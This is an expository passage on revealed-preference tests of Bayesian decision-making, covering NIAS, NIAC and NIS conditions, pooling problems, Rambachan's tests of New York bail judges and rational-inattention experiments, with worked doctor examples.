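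A doctor who knows every patient's condition but errs 20% of the time would produce exactly Table A and pass the test in the doctors' district, where 30% of patients are ill. The same doctor would fail in a district where only 10% are ill.

A defender can say that a slip of the hand is not a failure of judgement. NIAS assumes that people know which action they are taking and so could have switched, but someone who presses the wrong key does not know. Caplin and Martin leave such errors out of their model, in which each state of mind leads to one action. This is slightly awkward because they defend rational expectations by supposing that people have learned by trial and error. A doctor who still occasionally tries the less promising treatment to see what happens would look to the observer like one who makes random errors.

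Experimenters should therefore choose the prior carefully. With two equally likely states, a person who errs at random passes unless the error rate reaches one-half. The subjects who guessed whether there were 49 or 51 red balls would have passed even if they had known the answer every time and pressed the wrong key on a third of their turns. Unequal priors make the test more sensitive, but they also make careless clicking more likely to cause a failure. Asking subjects to confirm each choice would prevent some of these slips.

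Running the task at both priors helps separate slips from poor information. At equal priors, someone who knows the state but errs 20% of the time produces the same table as someone who relies on a signal that is right 80% of the time. At a prior of 0.9, the first person still takes the action for the rare state 26% of the time. A maximiser with the signal never takes it, because the rare state has a probability of only 31% even when the signal points to it.

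### Pooled data

Few people make enough choices to fill a table by themselves, so researchers often combine the data of many people. Let λ_i be person i's share of all the choices and P_i(a,ω) that person's joint table. The pooled table is P(a,ω) = Σ_i λ_i P_i(a,ω), and if everyone has the same utility function,

Σ_ω P(a,ω)(u(a,ω) − u(b,ω)) = Σ_i λ_i Σ_ω P_i(a,ω)(u(a,ω) − u(b,ω)).

If each person passes with the same utilities, every inner sum on the right is at least zero, so the left side is too. An inequality that is strict for one person is also strict in the pooled data, because no one else's sum is negative. The pooled data therefore pass. This holds even if people have different information and see different mixes of patients, as long as the observer averages their joint tables and not their choice-probability tables.

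Pooled data can pass the test even when one of the doctors fails it. With utilities of 1 and 0, Doctor B fails, but if Doctor A sees three patients for every two that Doctor B sees, their pooled data pass. This is because 24% of all patients are ill and treated, compared with 22.4% who are healthy and treated, and the untreated include many more healthy patients than ill ones.

Pooled data can pass the test even when every person in the pool fails it. The doctor described earlier, with three drugs for three equally common illnesses, always recognises illness 1 but gives 60% of patients with illness 2 the drug for illness 3, and vice versa. Suppose one colleague always recognises illness 2 and another always recognises illness 3, and each confuses the other two illnesses at the same rate. Each doctor fails the test, but in their pooled data 60% of patients with each illness get the right drug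 and 20% get each of the wrong ones, so the data look as if they came from one competent doctor.

Pooling choices from people with different preferences can also make good decisions look bad. Suppose prize x₁ is on the top line 80% of the time, and two people can always see where it is. One prefers x₁, the other prefers x₂, and each always gets the prize they prefer. If they make equally many choices, together they click the top line half the time, whichever line x₁ is on. This pattern is Caplin and Martin's example of choices that no Bayesian with a preference between the prizes could make.

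Pooling data is less of a problem when doctors agree that the ill need treatment and the healthy don't, but disagree about how much each error matters. If they see the same mix of patients and each treats the ill at a higher rate than the healthy, then so does the group, and the pooled data pass for some positive stakes. If the mixes differ, the pooled data can fail. Suppose one doctor works where 10% of patients are ill and treats 80% of the ill and 60% of the healthy. Another works where 70% are ill and treats 30% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. If they see equally many patients, together they treat 36% of the ill and 47.5% of the healthy, which no positive stakes can explain.

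A single person's data can have the same problem if that person changes over time. Caplin and Martin use data that do not include the order of the choices, and they set aside explanations in which people are still learning how the task works. Someone who began with a wrong prior and corrected it halfway through might fail the test because of the early choices alone.

### Other ways of updating and of valuing risk

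With two states, two actions and unknown positive stakes, the test can miss bad updating. A doctor passes by treating patients whose correct posterior is above some cut-off and leaving the rest untreated, even if the doctor's own beliefs are badly wrong. A doctor who exaggerates or discounts every piece of evidence still ranks the patients correctly. This error moves the cut-off, and the observer attributes the change to the doctor's priorities.

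Neglect of the base rate is an example. Suppose a poor scan comes out cloudy for 60% of the ill and 40% of the healthy. A doctor who forgets that only 30% of patients are ill takes a cloudy scan to mean a 60% chance of illness, and treats. The correct figure is 39%. With known utilities of 1 and 0, the test detects the mistake, because 18% of all patients are ill and treated while 28% are healthy and treated. If the stakes are positive but unknown, the test misses it, because the doctor treats a larger share of the ill than of the healthy. The doctor's choices are then indistinguishable from those of a Bayesian with a prior of one-half. Even with unknown stakes, the test detects a doctor who reads the scan backwards and treats the patients with clear results.

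How much the test can show about attitudes to risk depends on the number of prizes. With only two, expected utility implies only that people prefer a higher chance of the better prize, which most rival theories also imply. An experiment that rewards subjects with chances of winning a single sum therefore can't detect most departures from expected utility, but those departures can't have caused a failure either.

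With three prizes the test can detect some of them. Suppose action a pays $4,000 in state 1 and nothing otherwise, while action b pays $3,000 in states 1 and 2 and nothing in state 3. After good news, the probabilities of the three states are 80%, 20% and 0, and the person chooses b, preferring a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. After bad news the probabilities are 20%, 6% and 74%, and the person chooses a, preferring a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 26% chance of $3,000. Many people find both choices natural, and the pattern is a relative of the one with which the economist Maurice Allais challenged expected utility in 1953. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of $4,000 at 1, NIAS requires

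U($3,000) ≥ 0.8 and U($3,000) ≤ 0.20/0.26 ≈ 0.77.

No number satisfies both, so the person fails despite updating perfectly. If the observer allowed a separate utility for each action and state, the same choices would pass.

### Testing judges with missing outcomes

Rambachan's study of New York judges (*The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2024) faces several of these problems at once. When deciding whether to release someone before trial, the judges are supposed to consider only the risk that the person will fail to appear in court. The observer doesn't know how a judge weighs a missed court date against a needless detention, what the judge learned in the courtroom, or whether the detained defendants would have appeared. Similarly, data on doctors' decisions to test patients for a heart attack show whether a patient had one only if the patient was tested.

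The exclusion restriction described earlier limits the utilities by letting them depend on some characteristics, such as race and age, but not on others, such as past missed court dates. Rambachan proves that even with this restriction, the hypothesis is untestable if the missing outcomes could take any value, because the judge might have had perfect information and detained only people who were certain not to appear.

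To bound the missing outcomes, he uses the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges more or less at random within the same courtroom and shift. Different judges therefore see similar defendants, so outcomes among those released by lenient judges can limit how many of the people detained by stricter judges would have failed to appear. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of 100 defendants with similar records, and 18 of them fail to appear. Even if the other 10 would all have failed to appear, the total is at most 28. A stricter judge releases 60 from a similar group of 100, and 12 of them fail to appear. At most 16 of the 40 defendants this judge detained, or 40%, would therefore have failed to appear.

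The test compares this upper limit with the record of other defendants whom the same judge released. As with Doctor B's morning and afternoon patients, no single threshold can explain the decisions if the people released from one group were riskier on average than those detained from another. So the judge fails if 45% of those he or she released from a second group failed to appear. Rambachan proves that a judge fails exactly when there is such a misranking among defendants who share the characteristics that may affect utility. The judge's private information cannot explain such a misranking.

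The main sample contains about 569,000 cases and 265 judges. Rambachan tests the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. Even so, splitting the cases by every recorded characteristic would leave about four in each group. He therefore trains a machine-learning model on the defendants released by other judges and uses its predictions to sort defendants into ten levels of risk. A poor model could hide misrankings but not create them, because a judge who follows the hypothesis makes none, however the defendants are grouped.

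The shares of the 25 judges who failed were:

| Characteristics that may affect utility | Before correction | After correction for testing 25 judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The headline figure of "at least 20%" is the lowest in the last column, and represents five judges. Allowing utility to depend on the felony charge as well as on race should make a judge's decisions easier to rationalise. The higher figures in the bottom row therefore probably come from dividing defendants into finer groups, which can reveal misrankings that averaging over coarser groups hides.

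In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) find that at least 64% of the judges fail when a new arrest counts as well as a missed court date. They also estimate the smallest share of each judge's decisions that must be mistaken. Among the judges who fail before correction, the median of this minimum is 31% if race and age may affect utility. For the median judge, these mistakes are as bad as a rise of about 10 percentage points in the share of released defendants who fail to appear.

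One weakness is that a check on the random assignment of cases failed for young black defendants, though for no other group, and most of the largest misrankings involve black defendants. But many judges also fail under a different method, which ignores the assignment and assumes that detained defendants are at most some number of times as risky as released ones.

### What the judges got wrong

All the largest misrankings involve defendants in the two highest or two lowest of the ten levels of predicted risk. When Rambachan and Ludwig test only the middle levels, every judge passes. The judges who fail the full test seem to treat the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they are.

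The exclusion restriction lets Rambachan draw this conclusion even though beliefs are confounded with utilities. If the stakes are the same for the riskiest and the safest defendants, the stakes cancel when he compares the judge's effective thresholds for the two groups, and any remaining difference comes from beliefs. In his illustration, the true risks are 80% and 20%, so the odds are 4 and 1/4, a ratio of 16. A judge who believes the risks are 67% and 33% has odds of 2 and 1/2, a ratio of only 4. A judge who believes they are 75% and 43% has the same ratio. The comparison shows that both judges underreact, but it cannot show which is right about the general level of risk.

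Underreaction may be a sign of inattention, but Rambachan does not test for particular causes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on artificial intelligence and judicial decisions, suggests that judges may also mispredict because they respond to irrelevant signals. It also notes that decisions to jail people often involve more than the risk of reoffending, which is the obvious defence for a judge who fails the test.

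Rambachan and Ludwig accept that a failure may mean the exclusion restriction is wrong. Their example is family circumstances, which the judge may learn about in court but the data do not record. Suppose defendants with a certain family situation are more likely to miss their court date, and the judge is also more reluctant to jail them. The judge would then release risky defendants on purpose, and the test would count this as a mistake. Allowing the stakes to depend on race, age or the charge doesn't remove this possibility. The results also predate New York's 2019 bail reform.

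Earlier work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared the pooled decisions of New York's judges with those of an algorithm. Rambachan points out that such a comparison can identify mistakes only if all judges have the same utilities and private information, and if their utilities do not vary with the defendant. He avoids these assumptions by testing each judge separately, which also lets him examine whose decisions an algorithm would improve. He measures the results by a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions, taking the worst case that the missing outcomes allow. For the judges who failed the test, letting an algorithm decide only the cases at the extremes of predicted risk is never worse than leaving every case to the judge, and improves this measure by up to 20%. Letting it decide all their cases can make the measure up to 25% worse, depending on the weight given to needless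 detention, perhaps because these judges have useful information about medium-risk defendants that the algorithm lacks.

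## What is gained by observing several decision problems?

With one decision problem, the observer can choose utilities to fit a single table and suppose that the decision maker learned whatever would explain it. Several problems leave the observer less freedom, because the same utilities have to fit every table and the decision maker could have used what they learned for one decision in making another, perhaps at some cost.

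### One utility function for every table

Doctor B's choices fit any positive stakes for which B, the benefit of treating an ill patient, is between 1.46 and 5.83 times C, the harm of treating a healthy one. Suppose that this harm comes entirely from one side effect. One month the usual drug runs out, and the doctor makes exactly the same choices with a substitute that cures just as well but causes the side effect in five times as many healthy patients. For an expected-utility maximiser, five times the chance of the side effect means five times the expected harm, so the stakes are now B and 5C.

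The table for that month is Table B again, and it passes by itself, because some stakes put B/(5C) between 1.46 and 5.83. But the two months require different values of B/C:

| | Lower limit on B/C | Upper limit on B/C |
|---|---|---|
| Usual drug | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| Substitute | 7.29 | 29.17 |

No single ratio is in both ranges, so the tables jointly fail the test. The refutation certificate combines one switch from each month. Leaving patients untreated when the usual drug is available requires 0.35C − 0.06B ≥ 0, and treating them with the substitute requires 0.24B − 1.75C ≥ 0. If both hold, four times the first expression plus the second must also be at least zero, but that sum is −0.35C, which is negative when C is positive. Allowing unusual preferences, in which B or C is not positive, doesn't help, because the four inequalities together force both B and C to be zero.

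The doctor may have had quite different information in the two months, but this does not affect the result, because NIAS holds within each month whatever the signals were. An observer who doubts the result has better reason to question the assumption that five times the risk is five times as bad. A doctor who hardly distinguishes a 1% risk from a 5% risk would fail the test because of that assumption.

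Each problem adds its own NIAS inequalities to one system with the same unknown utilities. The utilities must fit every table, so adding a problem can shrink the set of utilities that fit but never enlarge it. If the substitute had only doubled the risk, Doctor B's unchanged choices would have passed, but B/C would have had to be between 2.92 and 5.83, a narrower range than before.

The observer must know how the payoffs in the different problems are related. If the substitute had caused some unfamiliar side effect, the harm from that effect would have been a new unknown, and the second table would not have constrained the first. Experimenters avoid this difficulty by using the same prizes throughout.

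### Choosing what to learn

The doctor also decides how much to find out. A second scan and a careful reading of the notes both take time. Models of *rational inattention* assume that people choose their information to maximise expected utility minus the cost of that information, with the same cost function in every problem. NIAS cannot test this assumption, because it tests only whether people used their information well.

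Suppose Doctor A earns a bonus for every right decision. The bonus is worth 1 in an ordinary month and 10 in a month when the hospital audits its results. The mix of patients is the same in both. In ordinary months, the doctor produces Table A and makes the right decision for 80% of patients. In audited months, the doctor treats 60% of the ill and 20% of the healthy:

| | Treated, ill | Treated, healthy | Untreated, ill | Untreated, healthy | Right decisions |
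|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 80% |
| Audited month | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 74% |

Both tables satisfy NIAS, but the doctor looked more carefully when less was at stake. The expected bonuses for one patient from each month add up to 0.80 + 7.40 = 8.20. If the doctor had learned in each month what he or she learned in the other, the total would have been 0.74 + 8.00 = 8.74. The total cost of learning would have been the same, since the doctor would still have acquired the same two sets of information, so no cost function can explain these choices.

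To state the general condition, we need the value in one problem of what someone learned in another. Take the cards from the proof of the NIAS theorem, with one card for each action in problem j, and give them to the decision maker in problem i. After reading a card, the decision maker takes the best action available in problem i. The resulting expected utility is

V(i,j) = Σ_a max_b Σ_ω P_j(a,ω) u_i(b,ω),

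where a ranges over the actions in problem j and b over those in problem i, and u_i(b,ω) is the utility that b yields in problem i. Caplin and Dean named their condition No Improving Attention Cycles, or NIAC. It requires, for every list of problems 1, 2, …, J,

V(1,1) + V(2,2) + … + V(J,J) ≥ V(1,2) + V(2,3) + … + V(J,1).

On the left side, each problem keeps its own cards. On the right side, each problem gets the cards from the next one on the list, and the last problem gets the cards from the first. With only one problem, the two sides are identical, so NIAC places no restriction on choices.

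Checking pairs of problems is not enough. Suppose a doctor works in three clinics and has to say whether each patient has conditions X, Y and Z. Half of all patients have each condition, independently of the others. The utility of being right about a condition depends on the clinic, and in each clinic the doctor tests for only one:

| | X | Y | Z | Doctor tests for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | X |
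| Clinic 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | Y |
| Clinic 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | Z |

Without a test the doctor is right half the time, so a test adds half the utility in the table. The three tests currently add 2 each, or 6 in total. Exchanging tests between any two clinics would lower their combined gain from 4 to 3.5, because one clinic would gain 3 and the other 0.5. But testing for Y in clinic 1, Z in clinic 2 and X in clinic 3 would add 9 in total. The doctor therefore violates NIAC, although no exchange between two clinics would increase the total gain.

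### Caplin and Dean's theorem

Caplin and Dean prove that, for a given prior and utility function, the tables satisfy NIAS and NIAC if and only if there is a single cost function under which the decision maker learns optimally in every problem and then acts optimally.

Optimal learning implies NIAC. If the doctor learned optimally in each problem, the value of what the doctor learned there, minus its cost, was at least as high as the value in that same problem of what the doctor learned in the next one, minus its cost. Caplin and Dean add up these inequalities around the cycle of problems. Every cost appears once on each side, so the costs cancel, and the remaining inequality between values is NIAC.

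The doctor may have known more than the cards show, but this cannot cause a violation. In the problem where the doctor had it, the full information is worth exactly as much as the cards, because both lead to the same choices. In any other problem, it is worth at least as much. Replacing it with the cards therefore leaves the left side of NIAC unchanged and cannot raise the right side.

The converse requires a cost function, which Caplin and Dean derive from a matching problem that the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann studied in 1957. The problem is to match two lists of equal length, such as factories and sites, so as to maximise total value. Here the lists are the decision problems and the sets of cards. Any rearrangement of the cards consists of separate cycles, so NIAC implies that the observed matching has the highest total value. Linear programming then gives each set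 of cards a price such that, in every decision problem, the observed set has the highest value net of price. Caplin and Dean use these prices as the costs and give all other signal structures an infinite cost. The doctor therefore chooses the observed set in each problem, and NIAS ensures that the doctor follows the cards.

An observer can therefore look for the prices directly instead of checking every cycle. The task is to find a number K_i for each problem such that

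V(i,i) − K_i ≥ V(i,j) − K_j for every pair of problems i and j.

This system resembles one that Sydney Afriat used in classical consumer theory. In 1967 he showed that a finite record of purchases fits utility maximisation exactly when a system of inequalities, with an unknown utility for each purchase, has a solution. Caplin and Dean's theorem is mathematically equivalent to a version of Afriat's inequalities for general budget sets, whose boundaries need not be straight lines. The unknown costs of information correspond to Afriat's unknown utilities.

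### How much the choices reveal about the cost

Suppose Doctor A is right for 74% of patients in ordinary months and 80% in audited months, the reverse of the earlier case. The choices now satisfy NIAC, so some cost function explains them. The better information must cost at least 0.06 more than the worse, or the doctor would have used it in ordinary months too. It can cost at most 0.60 more, or the doctor would not have used it in audited months. Any cost difference from 0.06 to 0.60 is consistent with the choices.

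If learning nothing is free, the doctor's choices also limit the cost of the worse information. Leaving every patient untreated would be right 70% of the time, so in an ordinary month the information adds only 0.04 and cannot cost more than that. The choices are much less informative about scans the doctor never ordered, because an infinite cost would explain why they weren't ordered, but so would many lower costs.

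Caplin and Dean also show that some natural assumptions about cost add nothing to the test. If any cost function fits, then one fits that has all of these properties:

- more informative signals never cost less;
- choosing at random between two ways of learning costs no more than the average of their costs;
- learning nothing costs nothing.

An observer cannot refute these properties without refuting the whole model.

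Dean and Neligh (2018) point out in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* that the model is general enough to include cases where information is free up to a hard limit and unavailable beyond it. They regard its only substantive assumption as being that cost is subtracted from utility. The model would not fit a doctor whose tiredness made the bonus itself less enjoyable.

The cost may also depend on the prior in any way. NIAC therefore does not restrict how learning changes when illness becomes more common, and it can be used to compare only problems with the same prior. A particular form of cost requires stricter conditions. For example, *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition* replaces NIAC with a stronger condition, No Improving Posterior-Mean Cycles, in a model where only the average value of the state matters.

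The observer also needs to know something about the utilities, because every table satisfies NIAS and NIAC if all outcomes are equally good and all information is free. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) excludes this trivial solution by requiring the inequalities to hold with a positive margin.

### A fixed set of ways to learn

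A larger reward may not help someone see better if they are already seeing as well as they can. Models of *capacity-constrained learning* assume that a person has a set of ways to learn, which is the same whatever the rewards, and uses the one that is best for the problem at hand. Changing the rewards can therefore change only which one the person uses.

Two well-known theories have this form. Christopher Sims's 2003 version of rational inattention limits mutual information, calculated at the actual prior. The efficient coding models of Michael Woodford and others limit the most information that a person's perception could transmit under any prior, so the ability to tell states apart uses up capacity even when those states hardly ever occur.

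In the March 2026 version of *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin and colleagues prove that choices fit some model of this kind if and only if they satisfy No Improving (Action or Attention) Switches, or NIS. For every pair of problems i and j, including the case where i and j are the same, NIS requires

Σ_a Σ_ω P_i(a,ω) u_i(a,ω) ≥ V(i,j).

The left side is the expected utility of the actual choices in problem i. Under NIS, the person could not do better in one problem by using what they learned in another. If they had the same fixed set of ways to learn in every problem, they could have learned in problem i whatever they learned in problem j, so a violation would mean that they missed a better option. Conversely, if the choices satisfy NIS, the observer can take the sets of cards from all the problems as the fixed set, and the set from each problem is then the best one for that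 problem.

NIS implies NIAS. When i and j are the same, V(i,i) is the most the person could get by responding best to each card, and the actual choices reach it only if every action is already the best response to its card.

NIS also implies NIAC. This follows from adding up the NIS inequalities for the problems in a cycle, with the next problem as j in each. The left sides sum to V(1,1) + … + V(J,J), because the choices satisfy NIAS, and the right sides sum to the value after the rotation.

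NIAC does not imply NIS. NIAC allows a gain in one problem if the exchange causes at least as large a loss elsewhere, whereas NIS allows no gain. When Doctor A is right for 74% of patients in ordinary months and 80% in audited ones, the choices satisfy NIAS and NIAC. But they violate NIS, because using the better information in an ordinary month would raise the expected bonus from 0.74 to 0.80. The doctor's failure to use it is consistent with a cost of learning but not with a fixed set of ways to learn.

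Someone with a fixed set may still learn different things in different problems. Suppose the doctor can order the original scan or look for the unmistakable sign of illness, but not both. The scan is worth more when deciding on the ordinary treatment, and the sign when deciding on the riskier operation. A doctor who uses each for the decision where it is worth more satisfies NIS, while one who swaps them violates both NIS and NIAC.

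### Raising the reward for the same task

NIAC and NIS make especially simple predictions when only the size of the reward changes. Suppose a right answer is worth s in one problem and a larger amount t in the other, a wrong answer is worth nothing, and the person is right with probability p when the reward is s and q when it is t. If the choices satisfy NIAS, the best response to each card is the same in both problems, and NIAC requires

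sp + tq ≥ sq + tp, or (t − s)(q − p) ≥ 0.

Accuracy must therefore not fall when the reward rises. NIS requires both sp ≥ sq and tq ≥ tp, so accuracy must stay the same.

Experiment 1.2 in the published version of Dean and Neligh's paper has this design. It produced the data on people who guessed whether a screen of 100 balls had 49 or 51 red ones. A right guess earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 *probability points*, each giving a 1% chance of winning $40, so expected utility is proportional to the number of points. The 52 subjects made 50 guesses at each of the four levels, and the experimenters drew one guess at random to determine the payment.

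In an earlier version of *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2017) explain that they set no time limit, so subjects could count the balls, and a few did. Subjects could not leave early by rushing, because everyone had to stay until the last person had finished. Dean and Neligh therefore attribute the errors to an unwillingness to put in time and effort rather than an inability to see the balls. They also rearranged the balls between screens so that nobody could learn to recognise a pattern.

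Caplin and colleagues work through the comparison between the two lowest rewards. The pooled joint tables are:

| | 49 red balls | 51 red balls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points: guessed 49 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 5 points: guessed 51 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 40 points: guessed 49 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 40 points: guessed 51 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Both tables satisfy NIAS. The subjects were right 67% of the time for 5 points and 71% of the time for 40. The expected utilities, in probability points, are:

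| | Using what they learned for 5 points | Using what they learned for 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 5 points | 5 × 0.67 = 3.35 | 5 × 0.71 = 3.55 |
| Reward of 40 points | 40 × 0.67 = 26.80 | 40 × 0.71 = 28.40 |

(Caplin and colleagues give 3.34 for the first figure, and both 3.55 and 3.56 for the one beside it. The small differences come from rounding.)

For NIAC, the actual choices are worth 3.35 + 28.40 = 31.75. Exchanging what the subjects learned would give 3.55 + 26.80 = 30.35, which is lower, so the choices pass. For NIS, the observer compares the figures in each row separately. The subjects got 3.35 when the reward was 5 points but could have got 3.55 by looking as carefully as they did when it was 40, so the choices fail.

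Pooling the subjects cannot have caused this failure. If every subject had satisfied NIS, the pooled choices would have satisfied it too, because the best response to the pooled cards is worth no more than the average value of each subject's best response to their own cards. So, leaving sampling error aside, at least one subject must have violated NIS.

Subjects may not have bothered to use their full capacity for 5 points, but that makes sense only if attention has a cost, which a fixed-capacity model does not include. The required cost is small. The extra attention that subjects gave for 40 points must have had a cost to them of between 0.20 and 1.6 probability points, or 8 to 64 cents of expected winnings if that guess determined the payment. Caplin and colleagues find failures of NIS in most of the other visual tasks they examine, and report one for a machine-learning system that detects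 pneumonia.

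## What can be tested with other kinds of data?

Most records of real decisions leave out the state. Hospital records show whom doctors treated but not always who was ill, and shop records show what customers bought but not what they overlooked. Economists have devised tests for several kinds of incomplete record. Each test makes up for the missing data with assumptions, for example that the observer knows the utilities or that several people saw the same evidence.

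### Action frequencies without the state

Suppose the observer knows that Doctor B treats 59% of patients, but never learns which patients were ill. In *Revealed Information*, Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025) ask when such a frequency is consistent with a known prior and known utilities. It is consistent if some joint table, not necessarily the doctor's real one, has the observed action frequencies and the known prior, and satisfies NIAS.

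An equivalent condition avoids searching through tables. Each action is optimal for some range of beliefs, and a Bayesian's beliefs must average out to the prior. So the observer must be able to pick one belief from each action's range such that their average, weighted by the action frequencies, equals the prior. With two states, let l(a) and h(a) be the lowest and highest probabilities of illness at which action a is optimal. The choices pass if and only if

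Σ_a P(a)l(a) ≤ μ(ill) ≤ Σ_a P(a)h(a).

With utilities of 1 and 0, treating is optimal when the probability of illness is between 0.5 and 1, and not treating is optimal when it is between 0 and 0.5. A doctor who treats a share t of all patients therefore passes if

0.5t ≤ 0.3 ≤ t + 0.5(1 − t).

The second inequality always holds, because its right side is at least 0.5. The first requires t to be at most 0.6, which is the limit the drug company faced when it wanted to maximise sales. The three doctors treat 38%, 59% and 41% of their patients, so all three pass. Doctors B and C failed at these utilities when the data included the states.

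If the observer knows only that treating the ill is a gain and treating the healthy is a loss, no treatment rate can refute the hypothesis. Suppose 30% of patients are ill and the doctor has no other information. If the doctor's utilities make treatment worthwhile at exactly a 30% chance of illness, the doctor is indifferent and could treat any share of patients. Doval and colleagues give the same reason for not studying the case in which the observer may choose both the prior and the utilities.

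The frequencies still limit what the stakes can be. For Doctor B, the benefit of treating an ill patient must be at least 0.97 times the harm of treating a healthy one, with no upper limit. When the observer also had data on the states, this ratio had to be between 1.46 and 5.83.

An observer who knows the utilities but not the prior can use the inequalities to put bounds on the prior. If a doctor with utilities of 1 and 0 treats 59% of patients, the share who are ill must be between 29.5% and 79.5%. This could be useful for studying bail decisions, where it is easy to count how often a judge grants bail but hard to find out what the detained defendants would have done.

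With three states, the conditions also compare pairs of actions. If a doctor prescribes three drugs equally often, and each drug cures only its own illness, then each illness must account for at least one-ninth of the patients, and the shares of any two illnesses can differ by at most one-half. With four or more states, these two kinds of conditions are still necessary but may not be enough. Doval and colleagues give an example with four states and two actions that needs one more inequality.

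### Prize frequencies across menus

Shop records may show what customers bought from each selection of goods, but not where each item stood on the shelf. Caplin and Martin's 2011 paper includes a theorem for such data. For each menu A (a set of available prizes), the observer knows Q_A(x), the share of occasions on which the person ended up with prize x. The observer has no record of the layouts or how often each occurred, and may assume any layouts and frequencies that would explain the data.

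The data have a Bayesian rationalisation if and only if there is a single prize utility U that satisfies, for every menu of two or more prizes,

Σ_{x∈A} Q_A(x)U(x) > Σ_{x∈A} U(x)/|A|,

where |A| is the number of prizes in the menu. In other words, the person must do better than someone who picks from the menu at random.

This is necessary because of what a person would get by always choosing the same line of a list. Some lines may be better than others, but averaged over all lines, this strategy yields the simple average utility of the menu, however often each layout occurs. A person who satisfies NIAS does at least as well as they would by sticking to any one line, and strictly better than they would with at least one of them, so they must do better than the average.

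For the converse, the observer can suppose that every arrangement of the prizes is equally likely and that the person gets x with probability Q_A(x) in all of them. If the person replaced one line with another, the new line would be equally likely to hold any of the prizes they did not choose, so they would get x with probability (1 − Q_A(x))/(|A| − 1). With this probability, every NIAS inequality becomes the condition above.

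With two prizes, the condition means that the person must get the preferred one more than half the time. Menu data can therefore refute the hypothesis even when the observer knows nothing about the person's tastes. Suppose someone takes x₁ over x₂ 60% of the time, x₂ over x₃ 60% of the time, and x₃ over x₁ 60% of the time. The hypothesis would then require U(x₁) > U(x₂) > U(x₃) > U(x₁), which is impossible.

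Larger menus allow stranger behaviour. In Caplin and Martin's example, a person always takes x₁ when the alternative is x₂ or x₃, and always takes x₂ when the only alternative is x₃. The preference must therefore be for x₁ first, then x₂, then x₃. But when all three are available, the person always takes x₂. This passes if

U(x₂) > (U(x₁) + U(x₃))/2.

The explanation is that the person can tell any two prizes apart, but confuses x₁ with x₃ when x₂ is also there. If the prizes are $10, $6 and nothing, a person who values money in proportion to its amount should take a certain $6 over an even chance of $10 or nothing. Always taking x₃ from the full menu would fail the test, because the worst prize is never better than the average.

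Models that attribute random choice to changing tastes cannot explain this example. In these models, if the person always takes x₁ over x₂, they must prefer x₁ on every occasion, so adding x₃ to the menu should not make them take x₂. Caplin and Martin therefore describe their restrictions as weaker than those of stochastic utility models. The test cannot detect that someone is ignoring good evidence about where x₁ is, as long as they still do better than the average.

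### A single person's sequence of choices

If the observer knows the utilities, even one choice can refute the hypothesis. Suppose referring a patient to a specialist is worth 0.4 to a doctor whether or not the patient is ill. Tossing a coin to decide whether to treat the patient would be worth 0.5 in either state, so no belief could justify the referral. The observer does not need to know the prior or whether the patient was ill. Abraham Wald and David Pearce proved that, in general, an action is optimal for no belief exactly when some random mixture of actions does better in every state.

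A sequence of choices is harder to judge, because people learn between one choice and the next. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* gives the example of a company that can invest in a project in two rounds, at a cost of 1 each. If it completes both rounds, the project returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. The company invests in the first round and then pulls out, which loses 1 whatever the conditions, so it would have done better not to invest at all. But it may have had good news before the first round and bad news before the second.

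The paper's condition takes this into account. A sequence of actions is impossible for a Bayesian with the given utilities if and only if there is a deviation rule that

- raises the payoff from that sequence in every state, and
- never lowers the payoff from any other sequence in any state.

A deviation rule may depend only on what the person has done so far and is about to do, not on what they will do later. So the company can't be advised not to invest if it will later pull out, because it doesn't yet know that it will. It can be advised never to invest, but it would then lose a gain of 2 whenever it would have completed the project in good conditions. No deviation rule meets the conditions, so the sequence passes.

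The observer can learn more from data on many companies. The companies that pull out lose 1 each, and those that complete the project gain at most 2. If a share γ of all companies pull out, the average payoff is at most −γ + 2(1 − γ), which is negative if γ is above two-thirds. Since the companies could have got zero by staying out, the data refute the hypothesis if more than two-thirds of them invest and then pull out. The observer needs no record of the conditions each company faced.

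In another example, a firm chooses between technologies X and Y. The right choice is worth 5 and the wrong one 3, but waiting to learn more multiplies the payoff by δ. Waiting therefore yields at most 5δ, while tossing a coin right away guarantees an expected payoff of 4. An observer who sees the firm wait can infer that δ is at least 0.8, so delay reduces the payoff by at most 20%. Comparing waiting only with the payoff of 3 that choosing X or Y outright guarantees would give a weaker bound of 0.6.

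The share of firms that wait and then choose X can be at most 3 − 2/δ, which is 50% when δ is 0.8 and 78% when δ is 0.9. (The paper's introduction calls this the limit on waiting in general, but all the firms could wait if each started with even odds and learned the answer by waiting.)

These conclusions depend on the assumed attitude to risk. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* proves that more sequences of choices can be justified for people who are more risk-averse. For example, suppose a right decision earns the doctor $100, a wrong one nothing and a referral $40. A doctor who values money in proportion to its amount should never refer anyone, because the decision more likely to be right earns at least $50 on average. If utility is the square root of money, a referral is worth 6.3 and a decision with an even chance of being right is worth only 5, so a doctor who thinks the chance of illness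 is about even should refer the patient. The theorem also assumes that what people learn does not depend on what they do, which is doubtful for a company that invests partly to find out more about a project.

### When every sequence passes

Many experiments on updating ask people which state is more likely and pay them for being right. Each answer is then optimal for some belief, so no single answer can refute the hypothesis. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, show that if subjects may have any theory about how the experiment works, standard updating can explain every pattern of behaviour, including those that look like overconfidence or excessive reluctance to change one's mind.

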